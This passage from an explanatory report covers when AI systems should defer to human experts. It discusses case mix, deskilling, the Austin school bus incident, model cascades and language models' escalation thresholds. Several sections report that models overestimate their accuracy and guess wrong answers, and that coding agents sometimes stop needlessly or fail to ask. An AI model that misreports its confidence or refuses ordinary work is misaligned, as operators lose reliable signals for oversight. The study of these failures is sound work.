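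Bondi and colleagues don't expect their exact results to hold for other tasks or for people with more expertise. They gave the same test to two specialists who work with the Serengeti photographs, and both did better when they knew the AI had deferred. Showing them the AI's guess had a less consistent effect.

The photographs also show why an expert's average accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on deferred cases. On a broader set, individual volunteers gave the consensus answer 96.1% of the time. The participants in the experiment were right on only about 60% of the deferred photographs, where guessing would get 50%. These participants were different people with little training, so difficulty doesn't explain all of the gap. Still, an operator who assumed a 4% error rate on the deferred photographs would badly overestimate the value of a review.

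### When the deferred cases are mostly of one kind

Deferral also changes the mix of cases that experts see. A radiologist who reads every scan sees many plainly normal ones among the difficult ones. The normal scans take little effort, provide practice and give a sense of how common each disease is. An AI that keeps the easy scans removes most of them from the radiologist's workload. In the running example, the AI would be wrong on 6.6% of all cases but on 25% of the 200 it defers, so what an expert has learned about the usual mix no longer applies.

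In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) measured how deferral changes the mix of cases experts see. They applied three common deferral methods to chest X-rays, using a training set in which 3.2% of the images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. If 3.2% of a hospital's scans showed a collapsed lung, about 12% to 15% of the deferred scans would show one.

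The imbalance can be much larger. In another test, the researchers removed most examples of one galaxy type from an AI's training data. With two of the three methods, that type's share of the deferred images rose from about half to about 90%. A model has fewer examples to learn from when a class is rare, so it tends to be less confident about that class and defer it more often.

To see how people cope with such a mix, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to classify 150 deferred galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. They randomly assigned each person to a set that was 50%, 90% or 10% smooth. All three groups saw images from the same two pools. Nobody received feedback or knew the proportions in advance.

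People did worse on whichever type of galaxy was more common. They classified smooth galaxies correctly 62% of the time when 90% of the images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 79% when 10% were. Overall accuracy was 75% with the even mix and about 65% with either uneven mix. People with an uneven mix did better on the rare type, but there were too few of those images to make up for the errors on the common type.

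These results are the opposite of the prevalence effect, which researchers have found in airport security and breast screening, where people miss dangerous objects or cancers more often when these are rare, typically no more than 10% of what they see. Pesenti and colleagues think their participants instead expected a more even mix. Someone who has answered "smooth" ten times in a row may start to doubt the answer, like a student who has ticked option C for several exam questions running. Psychologists call this the test-taker's effect.

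The answers fit that explanation. When 90% of the images were smooth, the reported accuracy rates imply that people called only about 57% of all the images smooth. They would have called about two thirds smooth if they had judged each image as they did when the mix was even, so they seem to have shifted their answers towards an even split.

A second, weaker piece of evidence comes from the uneven groups, where people who changed their answer after a long run of identical answers were more likely to be wrong. Pesenti and colleagues take this as a sign of growing doubt, but it could also happen without growing doubt. When most images are smooth, long runs are usually runs of "smooth", so a change after one is usually to the rare type and is often wrong. Changes after short runs are more often back to the common type, which is usually right.

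Professionals may react differently from people recruited online for a short session. Many receive feedback, and a radiologist may be more prone to the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss findings that are rare, than to doubts about a run of identical answers. Deferral could then help radiologists miss fewer collapsed lungs if it raises the share of cases that have one from 3% to 12% or more.

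There is little evidence that working mainly on hard cases tires people quickly. Accuracy in the galaxy experiment didn't fall over the 150 images. Pesenti and colleagues also cite a study by Hemmer and colleagues (2023), in which people felt more capable and more satisfied when they worked on deferred cases than on randomly chosen ones. Neither result is strong evidence about a full working day.

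Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling experts that the deferred cases may be an unusual mix. An operator could also send experts some routine cases. In the running example with a perfect expert, reviewing a band A case costs 8 units and avoids an expected 1 unit of AI error cost, so adding 20 of these cases a day would raise the daily cost by 140 units, from 3,200 to 3,340. The operator would also learn from these reviews how often the AI is wrong on cases it normally keeps.

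### Do experts lose skill when AI does part of the work?

A change in the mix of cases can affect an expert's decisions immediately, while skill may decline over months. The best-known measurement of such a decline comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination. The clinics switched the AI on or off for each examination depending on the date.

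The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with examinations done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the AI's introduction to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to it. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After they started using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular use of the AI made doctors less focused when it was off.

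Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or busier doctors may have examined them faster. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check the second possibility.

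Another reason for doubt is that detection with the AI switched on was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% doctors achieved before they had any AI, even though a randomized trial had found that this system raises detection by about a fifth. Doctors might have become worse even with the AI's help, but a change in patients or workload would also lower detection both with and without it. The loss may also matter less than it first appears, because the average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination barely changed.

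*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. It lists trends over time, changes in the mix of patients and seasonal differences as other possible explanations for that study's result.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill among 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

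| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first and last periods. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, almost none of that gain remained when they no longer had the AI.

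The two studies measured different things, because the Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Their trial also can't rule out a substantial loss. For experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval includes a fall in detection from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

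Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after clinics introduced the technology. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. But doctors may improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the AI.

None of this directly measures how receiving only deferred cases affects experts. The colonoscopy doctors still performed every examination, so any loss of skill would come from relying on the AI rather than from a lack of practice. An expert in the running example who once reviewed all 1,000 cases would now see 200. That could weaken their skill on routine cases, or strengthen it on difficult ones because they see more of those in the same working time. An operator could find out by regularly giving experts cases with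 known answers and tracking their error rates.

### The school bus in Austin

Experts can also make a simple mistake on a case that the AI was handling safely. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so state law required other drivers to stop.

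An empty Waymo car coming toward the school bus was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved, and there were no crashes.

The car was right to stop, and the hand-off led it to make a mistake. The question was clear and suggested the correct answer, so better wording alone might not have prevented the mistake. The NTSB's preliminary findings don't explain why the assistant answered "No", and the board is still investigating this and similar incidents in Austin.

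A system can protect itself against some of these mistakes by combining the expert's answer with its own estimate. Suppose a car is 90% sure that a bus's signals are active, and a remote assistant answers such questions correctly 95% of the time. If the assistant says "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 32%.

The calculation assumes that the car and the assistant make mistakes independently. With a one-in-three chance that children are boarding, the car should stay where it is and ask again. It makes sense to demand more evidence for a "No" because a wrong "No" could kill a child, while a wrong "Yes" would only delay the car.

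A second assistant would help most if they had a better view or more time. Two people watching the same unclear video are likely to make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent answers.

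## Can a stronger model take the hard cases first?

So far in this report, every case the AI gave up has gone straight to a human. A system can instead try a stronger model first and send a human only the cases that model can't settle. Developers call this a cascade.

In a two-model cascade, a cheap model first answers the case and gives a confidence score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system uses that answer. Otherwise, a more expensive model answers the same case and gives its own score. If that score is high enough, the system uses the new answer, and if not, a human decides. A case that reaches the human incurs the cost of both models and the human.

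In the running example with a perfect expert, the first model keeps bands A and B, where its errors cost 1,600 units a day. Suppose a stronger model costs 1 unit a call and gets half of the 200 cases in bands C and D right, and that its confidence reliably shows which half.

| Who takes the 200 hard cases | Cost of model calls | Cost of reviews | Total daily cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experts | 0 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
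| Stronger model, then experts | 200 | 800 | 2,600 |

The stronger model saves 600 units a day. Each call costs 1 unit and avoids an 8-unit review if the model settles the case, so calling it is worthwhile if it can reliably settle more than one case in eight.

A cheaper next step also changes which cases the first model should keep. Suppose the stronger model could reliably settle 80% of band B. Passing it all 200 band B cases would cost 200 units in calls and 320 in expert reviews, compared with 1,000 if the first model answers them. The total daily cost would fall to 2,120 units. The first model's coverage would drop from 80% to 60%, but experts would review 140 cases a day, down from 200 without the stronger model.

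### What overconfidence costs

Now suppose the stronger model is overconfident. It keeps the 100 hard cases in C and D that it gets right, but it also keeps some of the other 100 and gets them wrong. Each case it gets wrong saves a review worth 8 units but causes an error worth 100.

| Wrong answers the stronger model keeps | Expert reviews | Total daily cost |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 2,600 |
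| 5 | 95 | 3,060 |
| 7 | 93 | 3,244 |
| 10 | 90 | 3,520 |

If seven of the answers the stronger model keeps each day are wrong, the saving disappears. The model would still be right on 100 of 107, or 93%, which is above the 92% threshold, but at that accuracy its answers don't save enough to offset the 200 units spent on calls.

Overconfidence can also look like improvement to an operator who tracks only the deferral rate, because the model defers fewer cases. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, simulated a model whose failures sometimes gave the same signals as its successes. When 30% of failures did so, the system's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of cases it escalated fell from 47% to 37%.

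Thresholds that suit the test data may not suit live cases. In *CascadeDebate*, Chang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found that adjusting a cascade's thresholds during use raised accuracy by a relative 21% to 52% compared with fixed thresholds.

### A test on science and medical questions

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) tested a chain that runs from a small model to a larger model to a human. They described it first in a workshop paper, *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, and then in a NeurIPS 2025 paper, *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making*.

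Their system has two policies. The deferral policy calls the larger model when the small model's answer is too likely to be wrong. The abstention policy calls a human when the estimate of that likelihood, for the last model consulted, is too uncertain. As written, the abstention policy could accept an answer from the larger model that is probably wrong, as long as the estimate has low uncertainty. The rule in the running example avoids this because it compares the chance of an error with the cost of a review.

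To estimate whether an answer is right, the system asks a model to reply "yes" or "no" and calculates

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

where each P is the probability the model gives to that reply. It then adjusts the result using 100 questions with known answers. Either the small model can check its own answer or the larger model can do it.

Checking is cheaper than answering because the larger model writes only one word. Fanconi and van der Schaar measure cost as the model's size times (input tokens + 5 × output tokens). By this measure, checking a 300-token answer to a 200-token question costs about 30% as much as writing a fresh answer with the same model. But the larger model has to check every case. At 0.3 units per check, that would cost 300 units a day in the running example, half of what the stronger model saves.

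The main tests paired a Llama model of 1 billion parameters with one of 8 billion. The questions came from two school science sets (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge) and two medical exam sets (MedQA and MedMCQA). Fanconi and van der Schaar compared the cascade's gain in accuracy per unit of extra computing with the gain per unit from using the larger model for every question. Passing questions to the larger model at random, without any checks, would do exactly as well as that baseline.

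When the larger model did the checking, the cascade gained 118% more accuracy per unit of cost than the baseline on ARC-Easy and 38% more on ARC-Challenge. On both medical sets, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. When the small model checked itself, the cascade showed no clear gain on any of the four sets. The cascade therefore worked best on the easier questions and showed no clear benefit on the medical ones, where an operator would most want it.

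A further test let the system adjust its thresholds as it went along. It aimed to minimize

P(error without a hand-off) + λ_c × average computing cost + λ_a × P(hand-off),

where λ_c and λ_a set the price of computing and of a hand-off relative to an error. A hand-off cost a tenth as much as an error, close to the 8% in the running example. Over 1,000 questions, the cascade had a lower total than either model alone on three of the four sets, with no clear result on MedQA. The NeurIPS paper adds MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and reports that the cascade beat single models in most cases.

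These results provide little evidence about when to call a human. No people took part, and the answer key stood in for the expert. The workshop paper's detailed formula for adjusting the thresholds gives no credit for cases a human decides, so a hand-off is penalized as much as a wrong answer, plus the fee. If the code follows that formula, calling a human would never be worthwhile. The models are also far weaker than those a hospital could use today, so the medical results may not apply to current models.

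### When the models make the same mistakes

A stronger model helps only if it can solve the cases the first model gets wrong, and its overall accuracy is a poor guide to this. In a small test with two coding models, Shaikh found that the larger one failed 19% of all tasks but 44% of those the smaller one had failed.

Different models also often choose the same wrong answer. On multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree more on wrong answers when they come from the same developer and when they are more accurate. A cascade built from one company's small and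 large models may therefore catch fewer errors than one that mixes developers.

Shared errors limit how long a useful cascade can be. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, searched for the best cascades from a pool of eight models on five benchmarks, including mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Cascades of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget. In 118 of 135 comparisons, allowing more than two models did not raise average accuracy, and the gain was never more than 0.43 points.

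Bouchard explains that a confidence score can predict the first model's errors well and still be a poor guide to which questions to escalate. If the score mainly reflects how hard a question is for every model, the system escalates questions that later models also get wrong. The ideal score would identify questions the current model gets wrong and a later one gets right. In simulations, a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks when the score was accurate and reflected only the current model's errors. The gains did not persist when an equally accurate score also reflected how hard questions were for every model.

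A human may be a better next step than a third model because people's errors tend to be more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Experts find some of the same cases hard as models do. The fallible expert from earlier errs on 20 of the 80 cases in band D. Suppose the stronger model reliably settles 40 of the 80. If the expert's errors are spread evenly, 10 of them fall among the 40 remaining cases, and the stronger model saves 1,240 units a day. If all 20 fall among the remaining cases, the expert gets half of those wrong, and the saving is only 240 units a day. An operator should therefore measure the expert's accuracy again after adding a stronger model.

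### When to skip the stronger model

Some cases should go straight from the first model to a human. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) adds a second, lower threshold for each model, and the system abstains immediately on cases below it. This can save money and time because small and large models are often unsure about the same questions. For example, if the stronger model could reliably settle 92 of the 120 cases in band C but only 8 of the 80 in band D, its calls on band D would cost 80 units and save 64. Skipping those calls would save only 16 units a day but would also spare 80 customers a delay.

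*Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems* (Hou, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that routes a question based on why the small model is in doubt. It can test a model's knowledge by rephrasing the question and checking whether the answers agree. If the small model seems to lack knowledge, a larger model takes the question. If the small model seems to know the subject but is unsure of its answer, the question may be ambiguous, so the system sends it directly to a human who can work out what the user meant. The method also sets the thresholds so that, with a chosen level of confidence, the system disagrees with experts no more often than a fixed limit, though this limits errors only if the experts are right.

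A stronger model also can't replace a human whose authority the rules require, such as the clinician who takes over Legion's pregnant patients. It doesn't help when only a human has the information, either. For example, a software agent can't learn whether anyone still uses a database table by passing the same files to a larger model. Fixed rules should send such cases straight to the right person.

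The extra step adds delay when a human has to decide anyway, but a cascade can also shorten the queue. If a stronger model cut arrivals from 9 an hour to 4.5 for the earlier expert who clears 10 cases an hour, the average time per case would fall from 60 minutes to 11, assuming the remaining cases took no longer to review. The stronger model also saves more when experts are scarce. With a limit of 100 reviews a day, it reduces the total cost in the running example from 3,900 units to 2,600, a saving of 1,300 units compared with 600 without the limit.

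### Escalating before the answer is finished

An ordinary cascade waits for the first model's complete answer. Shaikh's system estimates the chance of success while the model is still writing, and switches to the stronger model when that estimate, B, falls too low. If the only alternative is to finish the answer, it should switch when

B < q − γ/L + (remaining cost of finishing)/L,

where q is the stronger model's accuracy, γ the cost of calling it and L the cost of an error. This is the earlier rule for a fallible expert, plus a term for the work that stopping early avoids.

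Shaikh tried the idea, with a simpler fixed threshold, on 257 short programming tasks and two Qwen coding models. The small model alone solved 62.3% of the tasks and the larger one 80.9%. Escalating midway solved about 75% with 30.2% fewer tokens than letting the small model finish first. The system escalated 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through the small model's answer.

The token count gives both models' tokens equal weight, although the larger model has nearly five times as many parameters. The method mostly avoids the small model's cheaper tokens, so it probably saves a smaller percentage of money than of tokens. The test also covers only one pair of models and one run.

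### Consulting an expert without adopting the answer

Learning to defer usually assumes that the system adopts whatever the expert answers. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, let the system correct the answer first. For example, a forecaster who is always two degrees too high is useful once the system subtracts two degrees. The final prediction is

M + Δ(M − h),

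where M is the expert's answer, h the system's own prediction and Δ a correction that depends on how far apart they are. The system learns the correction from past answers, and decides whether to pay for a new answer before seeing it.

On four streams of numerical predictions, three of them based on real weather data, this method cost less than seven methods that adopted answers unchanged. On data from Jena, Germany, it consulted an expert in 96% of rounds at the lowest fee and in 0.1% when the fee was 50 times higher. At the highest fee, it cost almost the same as the best alternatives because there was little left to correct.

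The experts in these tests were simulated sensors or other models. Human errors may be less regular, and people may change how they answer once they know that a system adjusts their answers. The method also requires the true outcome for every case, even when no expert is consulted. This is possible when forecasting tomorrow's temperature, but not in medical cases where only an expert can supply the correct diagnosis.

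### Training with fewer expert answers

A deferral rule that chooses among several models and people must be trained on how well each of them handles different cases. Standard training requires an answer from every one of these experts on every training case, so 10,000 cases and three experts require 30,000 answers. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method that queries at most one expert per case.

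The method starts with many candidate rules and, as answers come in, discards those that do clearly worse. For each case, it picks an expert at random and checks how much the remaining rules differ on using that expert. The more they differ, the more likely the method is to request the expert's answer. Answers that were unlikely to be requested count for more in training, which keeps the estimates unbiased.

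In experiments, the method matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the expert answers, and saved more when there were more experts. It needs the correct answer to every training case in advance, so it reduces the work of learning how good the experts are but not of finding the correct answers.

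## Do language models know when to escalate?

Language models do not reliably escalate when they should. In the systems described so far, a rule outside the model usually compares a confidence score with a threshold the operator chose. Many agents built on language models have no such rule, so whenever the agent runs a command or sends a message without asking, the model itself has in effect decided against a hand-off. Models differ widely in how readily they escalate, and most act as if they were more accurate than they are.

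### Eight models and their thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who proved which threshold is best for a calibrated model, also measured the thresholds language models apply when nobody sets one. They asked eight models, two from each of four families, to predict real human decisions: whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person would rate higher.

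Each test had two turns. In the first, the language model read a scenario and a hint from a simple statistical model, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The language model then gave one sentence of reasoning and a prediction. In the second turn, it saw its prediction and chose to implement it or escalate to a human. Because the hint included an accuracy figure, the researchers could see how often the language model escalated at different levels of accuracy without relying on its own confidence.

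They then fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% as the model's implicit threshold. For example, if a model escalates 90% of cases when accuracy is 60%, and 30% when accuracy is 90%, its threshold is 80%. A threshold above 100% means that the line is still above 50% when accuracy reaches 100%, so the model tends to escalate most cases even when the hint is almost certain to be right.

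The table shows the thresholds and the results they would produce in the running example, assuming that the expert is perfect and that each model knows its accuracy in every band and applies its threshold strictly.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Bands deferred | Daily cost |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | None | 6,600 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | None | 6,600 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | D | 4,040 |
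| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | D | 4,040 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | C and D | 3,200 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | C and D | 3,200 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | All | 8,000 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | All | 8,000 |

None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts didn't mention costs and so gave the models no guidance on how cautious to be. By Chow's rule, a threshold of 53% suits an operator for whom an error costs about twice as much as a review, and 92% suits one for whom it costs 12.5 times as much, as in the running example. But an operator can't guess a model's threshold from its size or its maker. The larger Qwen model is 25 points more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini is 38 points less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. An operator who upgraded from nano to mini without checking could go from the best division of cases to no deferral at all.

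Real escalation rates change gradually with accuracy, and for several models they don't fall steadily, so the actual costs would probably differ less than they do in the table. The subject can also affect escalation more than accuracy does. In a further test on moral dilemmas involving a driverless car, all six models escalated between 68% and 100% of cases, and the hint made little difference for most of them.

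### Most models overestimate their accuracy

An operator also needs to know what accuracy a model's escalations imply when it isn't given a figure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this by removing the hint and comparing the model's new escalation rate with its earlier ones. Suppose the model in the example above escalates 40% of cases without a hint, the same rate as when the hinted accuracy was 85%. Its implied estimate of its own accuracy is then 85%. If it is actually right on 75% of these cases, it is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

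The researchers made this comparison for 304 pairings of a model with a type of case, and the model was overconfident in 201 (66%). The models' average accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%, but their implied estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B.

GPT-5-mini's implied estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but this average hid large errors. The estimate was as much as 38 points too low on some loan applications and as much as 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. An operator who used the model for both tasks would get needless escalations on the loan applications and unnoticed errors on the comments.

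Overconfidence also doesn't predict a low confidence threshold for escalating. Mixtral 8x7B greatly overestimated its accuracy but still escalated readily, while GPT-5-mini was underconfident on most types of case and rarely escalated. An operator therefore has to measure both a model's calibration and its escalation threshold.

This method measures confidence indirectly. A model might escalate more without the hint because it has less information rather than because it expects to be wrong. Also, if a model's escalation rate barely changes with accuracy, a small change in the rate produces a large change in the implied estimate. The 66% figure is therefore better evidence that miscalibration is common than of its exact size in any one model.

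### Telling a model what an error costs

To test whether stating the costs helps, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes the best threshold 75%. They also let the models reason longer before deciding. The table shows how often each model made the lower-cost choice.

| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
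| State the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| State the costs and allow more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither more reasoning nor stating the costs helped the Qwen model much on its own. More reasoning made its predictions more accurate, but it also escalated less, which cancelled the benefit. Stating the costs provided a basis for escalating, but the model seems to have needed the extra reasoning to work out what they implied. GPT-5-mini improved with either change, perhaps because it reasons a little even at its lowest reasoning setting.

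Even the best of these results is poor for such a simple task. The hint gave an accuracy figure, and the model only had to check whether that figure was above or below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B still chose wrongly in about one case in five.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour) almost eliminated these mistakes. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation: read the accuracy from the hint, subtract it from 100% to get the error rate, multiply by the relative cost of an error, and escalate if the result exceeds the cost of a review. After training on three of the four tasks, the model chose the option with the lower expected cost in 98% to 100% of cases on all four, including film ratings, the task left out of training. The method also worked with different wordings and with error costs from 2 to 50 times the review cost.

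Without the hint, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy figure, usually putting it between 75% and 85%.

The 84% overstates the model's skill, because a made-up estimate often leads to the right choice by luck. If an error counts as much as 50 reviews, the threshold is 98%, and any estimate between 75% and 85% leads the model to escalate, which is usually correct. If an error counts as much as two reviews, the threshold is 50%, and the same estimates lead it to act. The estimate matters most when an error counts as much as four reviews, because the threshold is then 75%, close to those estimates. The model made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time at that threshold, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

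The training therefore taught the model to apply the deferral rule but not to judge how likely its answer is to be right, which is harder. An operator who already has a reliable accuracy figure for each kind of case, like the four bands in the running example, can apply the threshold with one line of code. The fine-tuned model would be more useful where a written instruction contains the costs or the accuracy figure and software has to extract them.

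### How often current models guess

The eight models are now well behind the best available, so their thresholds are a poor guide to current models. More recent figures exist for a related question, which is how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Their company, Artificial Analysis, runs it on new models and publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, this is

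wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate covers only the questions the model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of those questions and a partial answer or none to the rest, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong.

| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum) | 59% |
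| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (maximum) | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 4% |

The two OpenAI figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the Gemini figures come from the test's own page. The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 follows from two other results on that page. The model answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answers about 12% wrongly, which is 57% of the 21% it doesn't get right.

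These rates can change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was later 59%, but the company had removed the easiest questions from the test in October, so the newer model doesn't necessarily guess more.

A low rate alone doesn't make a model useful. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. The rate also covers different questions for each model. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, so its rate is based on the hardest fifth of the questions, while a weaker model's rate includes many easier ones.

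Coverage, the share of questions a model answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong, give a fuller picture. Of 1,000 such questions, Claude Fable 5.2 would get 790 right and 120 wrong. If the other 90 count as deferred, its coverage is 91% and its selective risk is about 13%. A hypothetical model that got only 400 right, but gave wrong answers to just 4% of the other 600, would get 24 wrong and defer 576. Its coverage would be 42% and its selective risk about 6%.

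| System | Errors | Reviews | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 120 | 90 | 12,720 |
| Hypothetical cautious model | 24 | 576 | 7,008 |
| Experts only | 0 | 1,000 | 8,000 |

At the running example's costs, the cautious model is worth using even though it is about half as knowledgeable, while the more knowledgeable one costs more than sending every question to a perfect expert. If an error cost only twice as much as a review, the more knowledgeable model would be the better choice. In the test's net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. That 50% threshold is far too low for most of the uses described in this report.

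Claude Fable 5.2 would do much better on ordinary questions, since the test is designed to be hard. An operator can also add a separate confidence check instead of relying on the model to admit that it doesn't know. The figures show only that even the most knowledgeable models, unaided, often fail to admit when they don't know.

### When coding agents stop to ask

Agents can escalate too rarely or too often, and *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) includes both failures in its classification of users' complaints about agents. The most detailed public figures on how often agents ask for human input come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses about 500,000 sessions with the company's own coding agent, Claude Code.

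Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to Cosmic, a software company. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

A well-calibrated agent would ask more questions on harder tasks, but this behaviour is weak evidence of good judgement. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. To know whether an agent stops at the right moments, researchers would have to check what would have happened if it had carried on.

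The reasons for stopping are more informative. Anthropic used Claude to sort them, and these were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---:|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

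In at least 71% of cases, the agent needed a preference, an explanation, access or permission. The user's role in these cases is to supply what no one else can, rather than to be an expert who makes fewer errors. A threshold on the agent's chance of being right doesn't identify these cases well. An agent can be certain that two designs would both work and still need to ask which one the user wants.

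Users also provide information that the agent didn't ask for. Their most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The agent presumably should have asked first in some of these cases.

### Several agents and one person

A developer who runs several agents can face several questions at once. Some of the answers may already be in old messages or files, where an agent could find them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) works out when an agent should search, ask or continue with other parts of the task. Its example is a manager whose agents each handle one purchase and lack one detail, such as the longest acceptable delivery time.

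In each period, an agent can search the records or do work that doesn't depend on the missing detail. It can also submit a question and keep searching or working until the answer comes. The manager is available only in some periods and answers at most one question in each. If an agent finds the detail before the manager answers, it withdraws its question.

The aim is to minimize the expected total of four costs:

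Σ wᵢ × Cᵢ + Σ cᵢ × Sᵢ + Σ κᵢ × Qᵢ + η × H.

Here Cᵢ is the number of periods until task i is finished, and wᵢ is the cost of each period of delay. Sᵢ is the number of searches, and cᵢ is the cost of each search. Qᵢ is 1 if the agent submits a question and 0 if it doesn't, and κᵢ is the cost of interrupting the manager with that question. H is the total number of answers the manager gives, and η is the cost of the manager's time for each answer.

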